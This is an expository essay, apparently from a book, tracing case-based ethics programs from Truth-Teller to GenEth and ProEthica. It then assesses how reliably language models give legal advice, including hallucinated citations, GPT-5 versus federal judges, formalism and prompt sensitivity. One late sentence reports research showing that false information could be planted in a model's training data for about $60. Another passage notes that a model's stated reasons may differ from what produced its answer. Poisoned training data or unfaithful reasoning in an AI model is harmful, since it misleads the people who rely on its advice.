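In the mid-1990s, Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren of the University of Pittsburgh built Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. Ashley had also co-invented HYPO, so Truth-Teller is probably the most direct test of whether the legal method still works with moral knowledge.

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, treat law and practical ethics as similar fields because people in both have to argue for decisions that can't be formally proved. They also drew on medical ethicists who had revived casuistry, which is moral reasoning by comparison with cases on which people agree. One of these ethicists, Carson Strong, had proposed a procedure that starts by listing the relevant principles and duties, the possible actions, and the facts that can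 make a moral difference in cases of this type. The next step is to find, for each action, a clear case in which it would be right. The last is to decide which of these clear cases the current one most resembles. The Truth-Teller program handles only the comparison in this last step.

### Comparing dilemmas about honesty

Someone first has to describe each dilemma in the program's notation. The description covers the person deciding, the person who would hear the truth, anyone else affected, how these people are related, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. The notation includes about 80 types of relationship. The reasons fall under four headings from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

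In one pair of dilemmas, Victor, a young lawyer, has to decide whether he should tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit and has to decide whether he should ignore it.

Truth-Teller compares the two in four steps.

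1. It matches the reasons. Victor's client has a right to know that the lawyer is inexperienced, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. Both reasons come under fairness, so the program links them. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, and this has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. It rates the reasons by how serious the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is unselfish, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Clients depend on their lawyers, so Victor's fairness reason gets a high rating for trust and duty, while Terry's gets an average one.
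3. It selects the similarities and differences to present, depending on how comparable the cases are.
4. It writes the comparison in English.

In the resulting text, fairness gives both men a reason to speak, and benefit gives both a reason to stay silent. One could argue that Victor has the stronger case for speaking, because his client trusts him. One could also argue that Terry does, because children would see him being honest and his team would probably gain little from his silence. Terry's reasons for speaking are also all unselfish, whereas Victor might speak partly to win the client's goodwill.

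Truth-Teller weighs reasons as cautiously as HYPO does. It ranks one reason above another only if the first has more serious consequences, or does better on at least one of the other ratings and worse on none. It can also identify cases that have little in common. In another dilemma, a murderer asks Josh for the address of the murderer's surviving ex-wife. When the program compares this dilemma with Victor's, it begins with the threat to her life and treats the two as difficult to compare.

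However, Truth-Teller lacks an important part of HYPO. Its dilemmas have no recorded outcome, so nobody can cite one as a precedent. We can learn that Victor owes his client more than Terry owes the opposing players without learning whether either has to tell the truth.

Five professional ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as if marking short answers by undergraduates. McLaren and Ashley mixed in two texts written by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics. The graders knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. In a second experiment, they graded five more comparisons, all involving Victor, as a set.

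| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, on random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. But two human texts are too few to represent human performance, and the people compared different pairs of cases than the program did. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both limits and claim only that the program was somewhat successful. They also thank Strong for taking part in the evaluation, and he was presumably sympathetic to an approach that resembled his own.

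The graders' criticisms may be more useful than their scores. Several objected that the program never varies the facts of a case, for example to work out what Victor should do if the transaction were simpler. HYPO could do this, and McLaren and Ashley considered adding something similar. The graders also questioned some of the links between reasons, and one doubted that improving one's professional status and making money belong together under "producing benefit". American lawyers accept the Restatement of Torts, the source of IBP's headings, but other ethicists are free to reject headings from a philosopher's book.

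### Engineering ethics and the return of precedents

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers has a Board of Ethical Review that works somewhat like a court. Its published opinions cite provisions of the society's code and earlier cases, so they provide the precedents that Truth-Teller lacked.

The provisions are vague. McLaren (2003) argues in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that principles are difficult, if not impossible, to define well enough for a program to apply them by deduction. But experts who explain a decision usually connect the principle to particular facts. A program that collects enough of these connections has a definition of the principle by example, which McLaren calls an extensional definition.

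The engineers' code, for instance, requires them to put public safety first, and nobody could list everything this rules out. But suppose the board has cited the provision in two cases, one about an engineer who kept quiet about a cracked beam at his client's request and one about an engineer who approved a design without checking it. SIROCCO can store those facts with the provision and retrieve the provision when an engineer in a new case keeps quiet about faulty wiring.

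*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes the program as part of research into how people apply abstract principles to specific situations. McLaren and Ashley created a limited language for describing the cases and a web tool that helped people use it consistently. Given a new case in this language, SIROCCO suggests which provisions and past cases may be relevant.

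McLaren tested the idea by comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use the connections between principles and facts. The results supported his hypothesis that the connections help predict which principles and cases are relevant. SIROCCO also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases without this information, but worse than an ethics review board given the same task. Experts' explanations therefore seem to be useful in ethics much as factors are in law, though in both fields people had to put the cases into a form the program could use.

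SIROCCO gives a person material for deciding whether the engineer acted rightly and for building an argument, but it does not reach a conclusion itself. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren points out that abstract principles are poorly suited to formal deduction and that philosophers have never agreed on the best ethical theory. These are good reasons not to derive a verdict from a theory, but weaker reasons not to take one from the nearest decided case, as SHYSTER did in law. McLaren did not attempt that either, because he considered ethical problems too ill-defined for a program to decide.

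### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

The Andersons thought McLaren was being too cautious. They argued that a small enough part of ethics might be well defined even if the whole is not, and that advice consistent with earlier agreed decisions would be worth having. With their colleague Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, which gives a verdict on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

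The program scores each of the two actions on three prima facie duties, from +2 when the action strongly satisfies a duty to −2 when it seriously violates it. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief. He understands the risk and nobody is pressuring him. The scores are as follows.

| Action | Respect for autonomy | Avoiding harm | Promoting welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
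| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If we simply add up the scores, accepting gets 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and trying again gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the worker should try again. MedEthEx gives the opposite answer, because it follows a rule that it learned from examples:

> Challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate, even slightly, the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to promote welfare.

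This patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it. If he were refusing because of an irrational fear of medicines, the refusal would not be fully autonomous, and the harm would be enough reason for the worker to try again.

Giving the duties different weights would not solve the problem with adding. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) refer to their earlier formal proof that fixed weights cannot represent how these duties interact. The rule shows roughly why. Slight harm justifies challenging a partly autonomous refusal, so harm would need a large weight. But with that weight, grave harm would also outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, which the rule never allows.

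MedEthEx learned the rule by inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for a general logical rule to fit a set of examples. It started with a rule so broad that every action counted as better than every other, then narrowed the rule until it covered all the correct preferences and none of the incorrect ones. The Andersons supplied four cases with their correct answers, and reversed the two actions in each case to get four incorrect preferences.

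There are only 18 possible cases of this dilemma. Two degrees of autonomy, three levels of harm and three levels of lost benefit would account for that number. On this count, the rule tells the worker to accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. The other nine come out like this:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
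| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Great harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The rule learned from four cases gave the answers that the Andersons considered correct in the other 14. This sounds remarkable, but the rule consists of minimum differences between the scores, so one example can settle many others. If some harm justifies trying again, so does great harm. The same reasoning makes a legal precedent binding on any case that is at least as strong. For instance, these four cases would be enough to fill in all 18 answers:

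- a fully autonomous refusal with great harm and great loss of benefit (accept)
- a partly autonomous refusal with no harm and some loss of benefit (accept)
- a partly autonomous refusal with no harm and great loss of benefit (try again)
- a partly autonomous refusal with some harm and no loss of benefit (try again)

CATO's precedents leave most possible cases open, but MedEthEx covers its whole field because it represents so little of each case. For example, a patient with three young children has the same profile as a patient with none if the two patients' own prospects and reasons are the same.

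The learned rule treats doing harm as more serious than failing to help, as the philosopher W. D. Ross had argued, though nobody had programmed that in. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this particular rule before, though it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements.

A MedEthEx user answers questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores, applies the rule and gives advice with a justification. Answering the questions is often the hard part. A fully autonomous refusal has to be intentional, informed, and free of both outside pressure and internal obstacles such as pain, irrational fear or values that are likely to change. If a patient refuses surgery because her brother died under anaesthetic, someone has to judge whether her fear is irrational. With JusticeBot, the landlord similarly has to judge whether the word "frequently" applies, but the program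 also shows past decisions on both sides.

### From advice to reminders and driving

The Andersons next used the same rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. If a patient ignores the reminders, EthEl has to decide when to notify an overseer, who is probably a doctor. The Andersons saw this as the same dilemma, with the same three duties, and treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again.

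The overseer enters when the medication is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the same details for the lost benefit. EthEl raises the scores for reminding and notifying as the hours pass, and acts when the rule favours acting. A missed painkiller and a missed heart drug can therefore lead to very different responses.

EthEl reuses both the moral rule and the method that produced it. People had to decide that the two dilemmas were alike, despite some differences. A nurse who tries again is still talking to the patient, whereas EthEl reports the patient to someone else. This raises a privacy question that none of the three duties obviously covers. EthEl is also no longer an adviser in the sense used here, because it acts on its own conclusions.

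GenEth, from 2014, reuses only the learning method and starts without a list of duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds example cases, their ethically relevant features and the right answer to each. If two cases have the same scores but opposite answers, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that separates them, use a finer scale, or reconsider one of the answers. This step is probably the most useful part of GenEth, because it makes people explain why they judge similar cases differently.

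One of the dilemmas is whether a car should take control from its driver. It involves five features, scored in that order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), so taking control is better for staying in lane, worse for autonomy and otherwise no different. The ethicist says the car should take over.

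GenEth used six such cases to produce a rule with five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. One condition is that the action does better than the alternative at keeping the car in its lane, and another is that it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone would save the child, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. None of the six cases sets lane-keeping against someone's safety, so the examples did not rule out this result. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect that further cases would refine the rule. Adding the case of the child would presumably correct this mistake, but someone would have to think of that case first.

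### What do the matches with ethicists show?

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the five was the ethicist working on the project, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without that person, the result is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The lowest individual score was 75%. GenEth's dilemmas each have two possible actions, so random answers would have matched roughly half the time.

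About 60% of the questions used cases that GenEth had learned its rules from. It was bound to give the project's own answers to these, so they can only show whether other ethicists accept those answers, which matters because the method depends on consensus. The other 40% test whether the rules also work on new cases, but about 11 questions is very little evidence for four areas. Assisted driving had only two new questions, one of them about a driver going slightly over the speed limit.

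The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about refusals of treatment, the question for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. The Andersons respond that people are less likely to use an autonomous system for such a sensitive question. That may be so, but the ethicists' disagreement is a reason to doubt that agreement was as wide as the Andersons assumed for MedEthEx.

They also suggest that agreement would improve if the questions described the ethically relevant features more pointedly. It probably would, but the test would then be easier because it would point out features that someone has to notice in a real case. A patient who says she is tired of treatment, for example, may really be worried about being a burden. Graff considers noticing this sort of thing central to moral competence, and all these programs start after a person has done it. A high score means that the program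 weighs a prepared list of features much as ethicists do, which is useful but a small part of giving moral advice.

### Later advisers

Lukas Meier and colleagues presented METHAD in 2022 as a proof of concept, meant to advise on a wider range of clinical dilemmas. It uses the same three duties as MedEthEx but represents them in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which facts about the case raise or lower the values of the duties, which in turn affect the recommendation. Its developers used machine learning on training cases to set the strength of the network's links. These cases still needed answers that the developers could treat as correct, so to cover more dilemmas, they had to rely on agreement about more of them.

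The Andersons' ambition to make ethics calculable also has recent supporters. *Doing Ethics with AI*, by Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues including the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, proposes a field of "practical ethics engineering" that would turn ethical analysis into models a computer can run.

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a more direct successor to SIROCCO. The system works on opinions from the same engineering board but uses language models to put the cases into a structured form. It looks for nine kinds of item, including roles, principles, obligations, actions and events. An ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each kind of item, constrains what the models can extract, and a person reviews the results.

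One of the board's cases concerns an engineer who uses AI in design work. ProEthica extracted more than 130 items from it, such as the engineer's lack of competence in AI and the obligation to verify AI-generated designs. The user changed five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal link. The system then identified conflicts, for example between delivering on time and validating the design. It also identified five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

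This could remove much of the manual work that limited CATO and SIROCCO. But the published opinion already contains the board's analysis and conclusions, so the example doesn't show how well ProEthica would do with only a client's or an engineer's account of the facts.

Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested retrieval on 119 cases. Their structured methods found the precedents that the board had cited at three to eight times the rate of random selection. They also did better than comparing sections of text by embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), which is a harder comparison than the full-text search of SIROCCO's day. These multiples do not show how many precedents the methods missed. If random selection found 5% of the cited precedents, a method that did eight times better would still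 miss 60%. The board's citations are also an imperfect standard, because the board may not have cited every relevant case.

In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) reports that evaluators trained in engineering found each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting a case helpful. Rauch calls the method transferable, but the implementation so far covers only engineering. Rauch and Weber list medical and legal ethics as future work.

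### Should an ethics program give verdicts?

McLaren and the Andersons disagree about whether a program should answer moral questions or only help people answer them. The GenEth test gives each side some support. In each of the 28 dilemmas, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system, which suggests that some moral questions have answers that experts broadly share. But the disagreement over refusals of treatment shows that experts can still be divided in an area that seems settled.

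One advantage of a verdict is that people can see it and object to it. Anyone who thinks MedEthEx is wrong about a patient can look at the rule and the scores and find the step they reject. Errors can be harder to notice in a program that only retrieves cases. If SIROCCO fails to find the one precedent that would have changed an engineer's mind, the engineer can't tell from the screen that it is missing.

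MedEthEx, however, gives an answer for every case its user can describe. Unlike Anne Gardner's contract program, it cannot classify a case as hard and leave it open. This seems a more serious fault than giving verdicts at all. An ethics program could give an answer when agreed cases settle the question and otherwise present the closest cases on each side. When GenEth's rule prefers each of two actions to the other, as in the case of the child, the program could treat the contradiction as a warning, stop, and ask a person.

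None of these designs would yet help much with the landlord's question about eviction. SIROCCO's method needs published rulings, which do not exist for that question. The Andersons' method needs fewer cases, but people must agree on the answers and on the features that matter. Their website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps: find cases on which people agree, work out the relevant features and duties, derive a principle, and build it into a system. The program automates the third step, but the first two would be the difficult ones for evictions.

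### What carried over

The table lists what each project reused and what people had to supply.

| Extension | Reused | Supplied or rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| HYPO to Truth-Teller | Comparison by shared and unshared considerations, without fixed weights | Relationships, reasons and dilemmas; there were no decided outcomes |
| Truth-Teller to SIROCCO | The use of cases to give abstract principles a practical meaning | A language for engineering cases, coded opinions, connections to the code |
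| SIROCCO to ProEthica | Definition of principles by example, the engineers' code, the board's opinions | A nine-part description of cases, an ontology, human review of what the language model extracts |
| MedEthEx to EthEl | The three duties and the learned rule | The analogy between the two dilemmas, estimates of harm and benefit over time |
| MedEthEx to GenEth | Learning a rule from agreed cases | Features, scales, cases and correct answers for each area |

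## How reliable is legal advice from language models now?

The older advisers needed an expert to put each case into a form the program could use, but a language model can start from the landlord's own words. It can read that the tenant's employer pays her late, pick out what seems to matter under Quebec law, and reply within seconds. But this also removes the expert, who might have noticed a mistake.

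Lawyers often divide legal reasoning into four steps: identify the issue, find the rule, apply it to the facts, and state the conclusion. In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) treat finding the rule and applying it as the most demanding steps. The evidence is strongest for application, where the best models tested are very reliable if the rule is clear and someone gives them the right materials. They are less reliable at finding those materials, and researchers disagree about what a good answer to a hard case would look like. So the first stage of the strategy is only partly complete in law.

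### From a question to a cited answer

A language model that relies only on its training can produce citations that look real and are not. Most commercial legal assistants therefore use retrieval, which means that the system looks up sources first and the model writes its answer from them. A typical assistant would handle the landlord's question roughly like this:

1. The operator has already split statutes, decisions and commentary into short passages and stored an embedding of each.
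2. The system turns the question into searches and fetches the passages closest to it in wording or meaning. Filters can limit the results to Quebec, for example.
3. The system gives the model these passages along with the question and an instruction to rely on them.
4. The model drafts an answer and attaches citations to its claims.
5. A checking program looks up each citation in the database. A stricter check also compares the claim with the cited passage.

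An assistant with a good database can easily look up citations, so it should not cite cases that do not exist. Checking that a real source supports the claim is much harder. Linna and Linna list several ways to go wrong with real sources. The statute may have changed since the events in question. A special law, such as one protecting consumers, may displace the general one. A government bill may explain the purpose of a provision that parliament then amended, so the explanation no longer fits.

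Precedents cause a further problem because only part of a judgment is binding, and the court does not label that part. Suppose a judge in a case about a tenant who always paid on time remarks in passing that four late payments in a year would probably be "frequent". An assistant could quote this remark accurately and still mislead the landlord about how much it counts.

Cases described in similar words can also differ in important ways. *System L* (Li, Feng and Ng, 2026) gives the example of a festival organiser who rents a venue and then cannot use it because of a COVID-19 lockdown. A search might find Taylor v Caldwell, an English case from 1863 in which a concert hall was destroyed before the concert and the court excused the parties from performing the contract. But retrieval does not compare the two cases. A lawyer would ask whether a temporary ban should be treated like physical destruction,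 and perhaps whether the two sides should share the loss. CATO was built to teach students to make this kind of comparison.

Sometimes the user doesn't mention the legal issue. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a speeding driver hits a man who is pushing an e-bike over a crossing. Liability depends partly on whether the man counts as a pedestrian, but the account of the accident doesn't mention that question. If the assistant searches only for what the user describes, it may miss the relevant rule. Li and colleagues propose a design to deal with such problems but do not measure how often existing systems fail in these ways.

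### Invented citations and what tests found

Lawyers have filed court documents with citations invented by AI. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor writing in August 2025, mention a lawyer whom an Indiana court ordered to pay $15,000 for citing cases that did not exist. They also cite a May 2025 report on a database of about 120 such incidents. According to PYMNTS, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors. These reports show that people fail to check the tools' output, but we can't use them to estimate how often the tools are wrong, because nobody counts the filings in which the citations were correct.

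In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that were available in 2024. Some questions contained a false premise, to test whether the tools would correct it. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

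These figures describe earlier systems and should not be used to judge an assistant built on a model from 2026. The definition is still more useful than the percentages because it covers real cases that are misdescribed as well as cases that do not exist. If the Stanford team had counted only the nonexistent ones, the tools would have looked considerably safer, but a landlord who relies on a real case that says something else is no better off than one who relies on an invented case.

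More recent evidence on legal argument is encouraging but informal. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, had a language model answer questions that judges had asked at the US Supreme Court, and the answers resembled his own. In August 2026, Lawfare described a repeat of his experiment that used newer models and the questions from TikTok v Garland, a federal appeals court case. The people who ran it found the answers impressive too, but gave no scores. An advocate also makes the best case for only one side. HYPO's users could at least see the other side's reply, but a landlord who asks a model for a persuasive argument may not see it.

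LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the 112 American federal judges who responded use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 5.4% do so daily and another 17% weekly. They prefer tools made for law to general ones. Only 22.3% of the judges approached responded, so the exact shares are uncertain, and use is weak evidence of reliability. Judges are also better able than most users to catch a mistake, so a tool that is safe enough for them may not be safe enough for a landlord.

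### Applying a rule that someone has supplied

The clearest results on applying law come from a dispute about a car accident. The legal question is which state's law should govern a claim when the people involved come from one state and the accident happened in another. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges realistic case materials and 50 minutes to decide. They varied three things:

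- **The court's legal test.** In Wyoming, a fixed rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived.
- **The place of the accident.** It happened in Kansas or in Nebraska, which changed the state whose law should apply.
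- **Sympathy.** Either the plaintiff or the defendant came across as the more sympathetic party.

This makes eight versions of the case, and each judge decided one. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same case to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and published the results as *Silicon Formalism*. "Formalism" here means deciding by the legal rules alone, whether or not the outcome seems fair. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran also tested several other models.

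| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A model can score 50% without guessing. If it always chose the law of the place of the accident, it would be right in all four Wyoming versions and wrong in all four South Dakota versions. A developer could hope to find and correct a systematic error like this.

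The judges' wrong answers seem to have had a similar cause, at least in part. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary published by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report that judges who should have applied the looser standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. But judges also made mistakes in Wyoming, where that rule was the law. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the follow-up, reports that judges matched GPT-5's perfect score in two of the eight versions. Each of those two scores comes from only seven or eight judges, because the 61 judges were spread over all eight versions.

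GPT-5's result is good evidence that a model can apply a legal test correctly, even one worded as a standard. However, the experiment covered only one dispute. Running the model many times on the same eight versions of it shows that the model's answers are stable, but gives little information about how well it would handle a lease or a will. The experiment also supplied the relevant law, so the model didn't have to find it. And under the South Dakota standard, the "correct" answer is the researchers' reading of a test written to give courts some discretion.

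The scores also varied widely between models. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released only four months before GPT-5, did no better than chance. A housing tribunal that had approved an assistant built on one model would have to test it again after switching to another, even one from the same company.

Part of the landlord's legal question is what a tribunal would probably order. An adviser that had told both parties in the accident case to expect the legally correct result would have been wrong about nearly half of these judges. Real courts probably follow the law more often than this, because federal judges in an experiment have no clerks to help them and no lawyers arguing in front of them. But predicting a court's decision is a separate skill from knowing the law, and only knowledge of the law was tested here. IBP, the trade secrets program, was tested on its predictions of actual court decisions.

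### When the law leaves room

Posner and Saran had already tested an OpenAI model on a less mechanical question, whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision in a war crimes trial. The appeal was based on a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had designed the experiment for judges. Its four versions varied whether a precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically.

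Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Among the 31 federal judges who took part, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which they affirmed the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

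Students behaved differently from judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong link to sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that GPT-4o resembled the students, in that precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not.

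Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper that Claude drafted and they edited, mentions two of the attempts. In one, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. In the other, they explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Neither worked. Even when GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

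A judge who gave the precedent little weight may not have made a legal error, because Spamann and Klöhn describe it as weak, meaning that it gives a court some reason to decide one way without forcing it to. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o got the law right and the judges got it wrong. Unlike the accident case, this one has no defined correct result to score the answers against, so we can say only what influenced them.

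*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a larger study, confirms much of this pattern. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The experiments used short invented cases in which following the rule conflicted with a just outcome. People tended to balance the two. The models, when told to follow the law, largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. Asking for reasons or showing precedents affected the human participants but made little difference to the models.

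None of these studies shows whether a model can recognise a hard case. Linna and Linna point out that a judge has to decide every case, while a scholar may leave a question open. An adviser, like a scholar, could tell the landlord that the law does not settle the matter. Anne Gardner's contract program was designed to do this. An experiment that accepts only "affirm" or "reverse" gives no credit for that answer.

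### Is the consistency a strength?

One reading is that the models did what judges are supposed to do. A defendant's sentence should not depend on how likeable the case file makes him sound, and Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias. People also need to know in advance what the law requires, which is difficult if federal judges split almost evenly over an ordinary car accident.

Posner and Saran favour the opposite reading. They argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. Their main evidence is the resemblance between GPT-4o and the students. They say we have to conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, unless we think students make better judges than professionals do. They also doubt there are many cases in which strict application of the rules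 is desirable and emotion would get in the way.

The argument from students is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges are presumably better than students at much of the job, such as running a hearing or assessing a witness, so they could be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a sympathetic portrait. The accident experiment also does little to support the argument. Sympathy had no effect on the judges in it, so compassion for one of the parties can't explain why they departed from the law. Posner and Saran reply that a standard gives judges some freedom, and that the judges' inconsistency may reflect an effort to avoid bad results. That could be true of the South Dakota versions, but it doesn't explain the mistakes in the Wyoming ones, where the rule was fixed.

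Norton's account of her own work as a judge suggests that the choice is less stark. She says that if the law compels a bad result, she will reluctantly follow it, but she may add a footnote objecting to the result or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers that they may get a decision they will regret, and suggests that they settle. An AI adviser could do most of this too. It could tell the landlord that the law probably allows an eviction, that the result looks harsh on these facts, and that an order for punctual payment would protect most of what the landlord cares about. To do this, the system must notice the harshness and mention it, which GPT-4o did to some extent even while following the precedent.

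*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a deeper objection that Posner made in an April 2026 lecture. He argued that models train on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges are influenced by things they leave out of their opinions, a model trained only on the opinions will not learn about them. The war crimes experiment supports this, since the judges' written reasons left out the factor that best explained their decisions. The same objection applies to CATO and the other factor-based programs, whose factors also came from published decisions.

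Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check the advice. By his own evidence, judges have the same problem, but they also work within institutions, including appeals, colleagues and public criticism, that do not depend on their reasons being sincere.

Consistency has a drawback when many people use the same system. If 61 judges disagree about a question, lawyers can see that it is unsettled, and some of the losing parties will appeal. If thousands of landlords ask one model what "frequently" means and it always answers five late payments, that threshold may start to look like settled law. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's, which they consider generally good, with some drawbacks.

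### How much depends on the wording and the model

The low variation holds only while the instructions stay the same. When Katz and Zamir added one sentence telling the models to decide by justice instead of law, the models disregarded the legal rules, which was as one-sided as their earlier formalism. Humans changed their decisions less because they were already weighing both. Two milder changes, prompting the models to consider sympathy and asking them to predict a judge's decision, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. These prompts shifted the models a little more than Posner and Saran were able to shift GPT-4o, which counts against the suggestion in Posner and Saran's summary that formalism is built into the model's architecture.

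The company that runs a legal assistant usually writes the general instructions, and users don't see them. Two tenancy advisers built on the same model could give the same landlord different advice if one company wrote "apply the law" and the other wrote "help the user reach a fair outcome".

The choice of model may matter too. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner discusses a study of how language models treat breach of contract, which lawyers have argued about for over a century. One view, associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, is that a contract lets each side either perform or pay damages. The other is that a contract is a promise, and breaking it can be wrong even if one pays. Rizner argues that choosing a language model is now part of this debate and is itself a legal judgement. The study is a working paper from Filevine, a legal software company where Rizner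 works, so it is not an independent test.

If models do lean towards different views on questions that lawyers dispute, a client who consults only one model would see no sign that another might advise the opposite. Few clients would suspect that their choice of product could affect which view they hear.

Some lawyers have similar worries about using models to interpret words. In a 2024 insurance case, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and the answer did not decide the case. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a panel at which one speaker argued that models cannot stand in for an ordinary reader, because their output depends on arbitrary design choices. She also cited research by Google scientists showing that someone could plant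 false information in a model's training data for as little as $60. Norton is concerned that a judge who consults a model may rely on information that the parties have had no chance to answer.

### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

The American Arbitration Association has gone beyond these experiments by using AI in real disputes. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025, the association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want decided from documents, without a hearing. Posner cited it in his lecture as a reason to think that AI may spread in private arbitration before it does in the courts, since such systems could deliver decisions faster and at much lower cost.

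The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. It then analyses the dispute and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. Despite its name, the system is therefore an adviser to the arbitrator.

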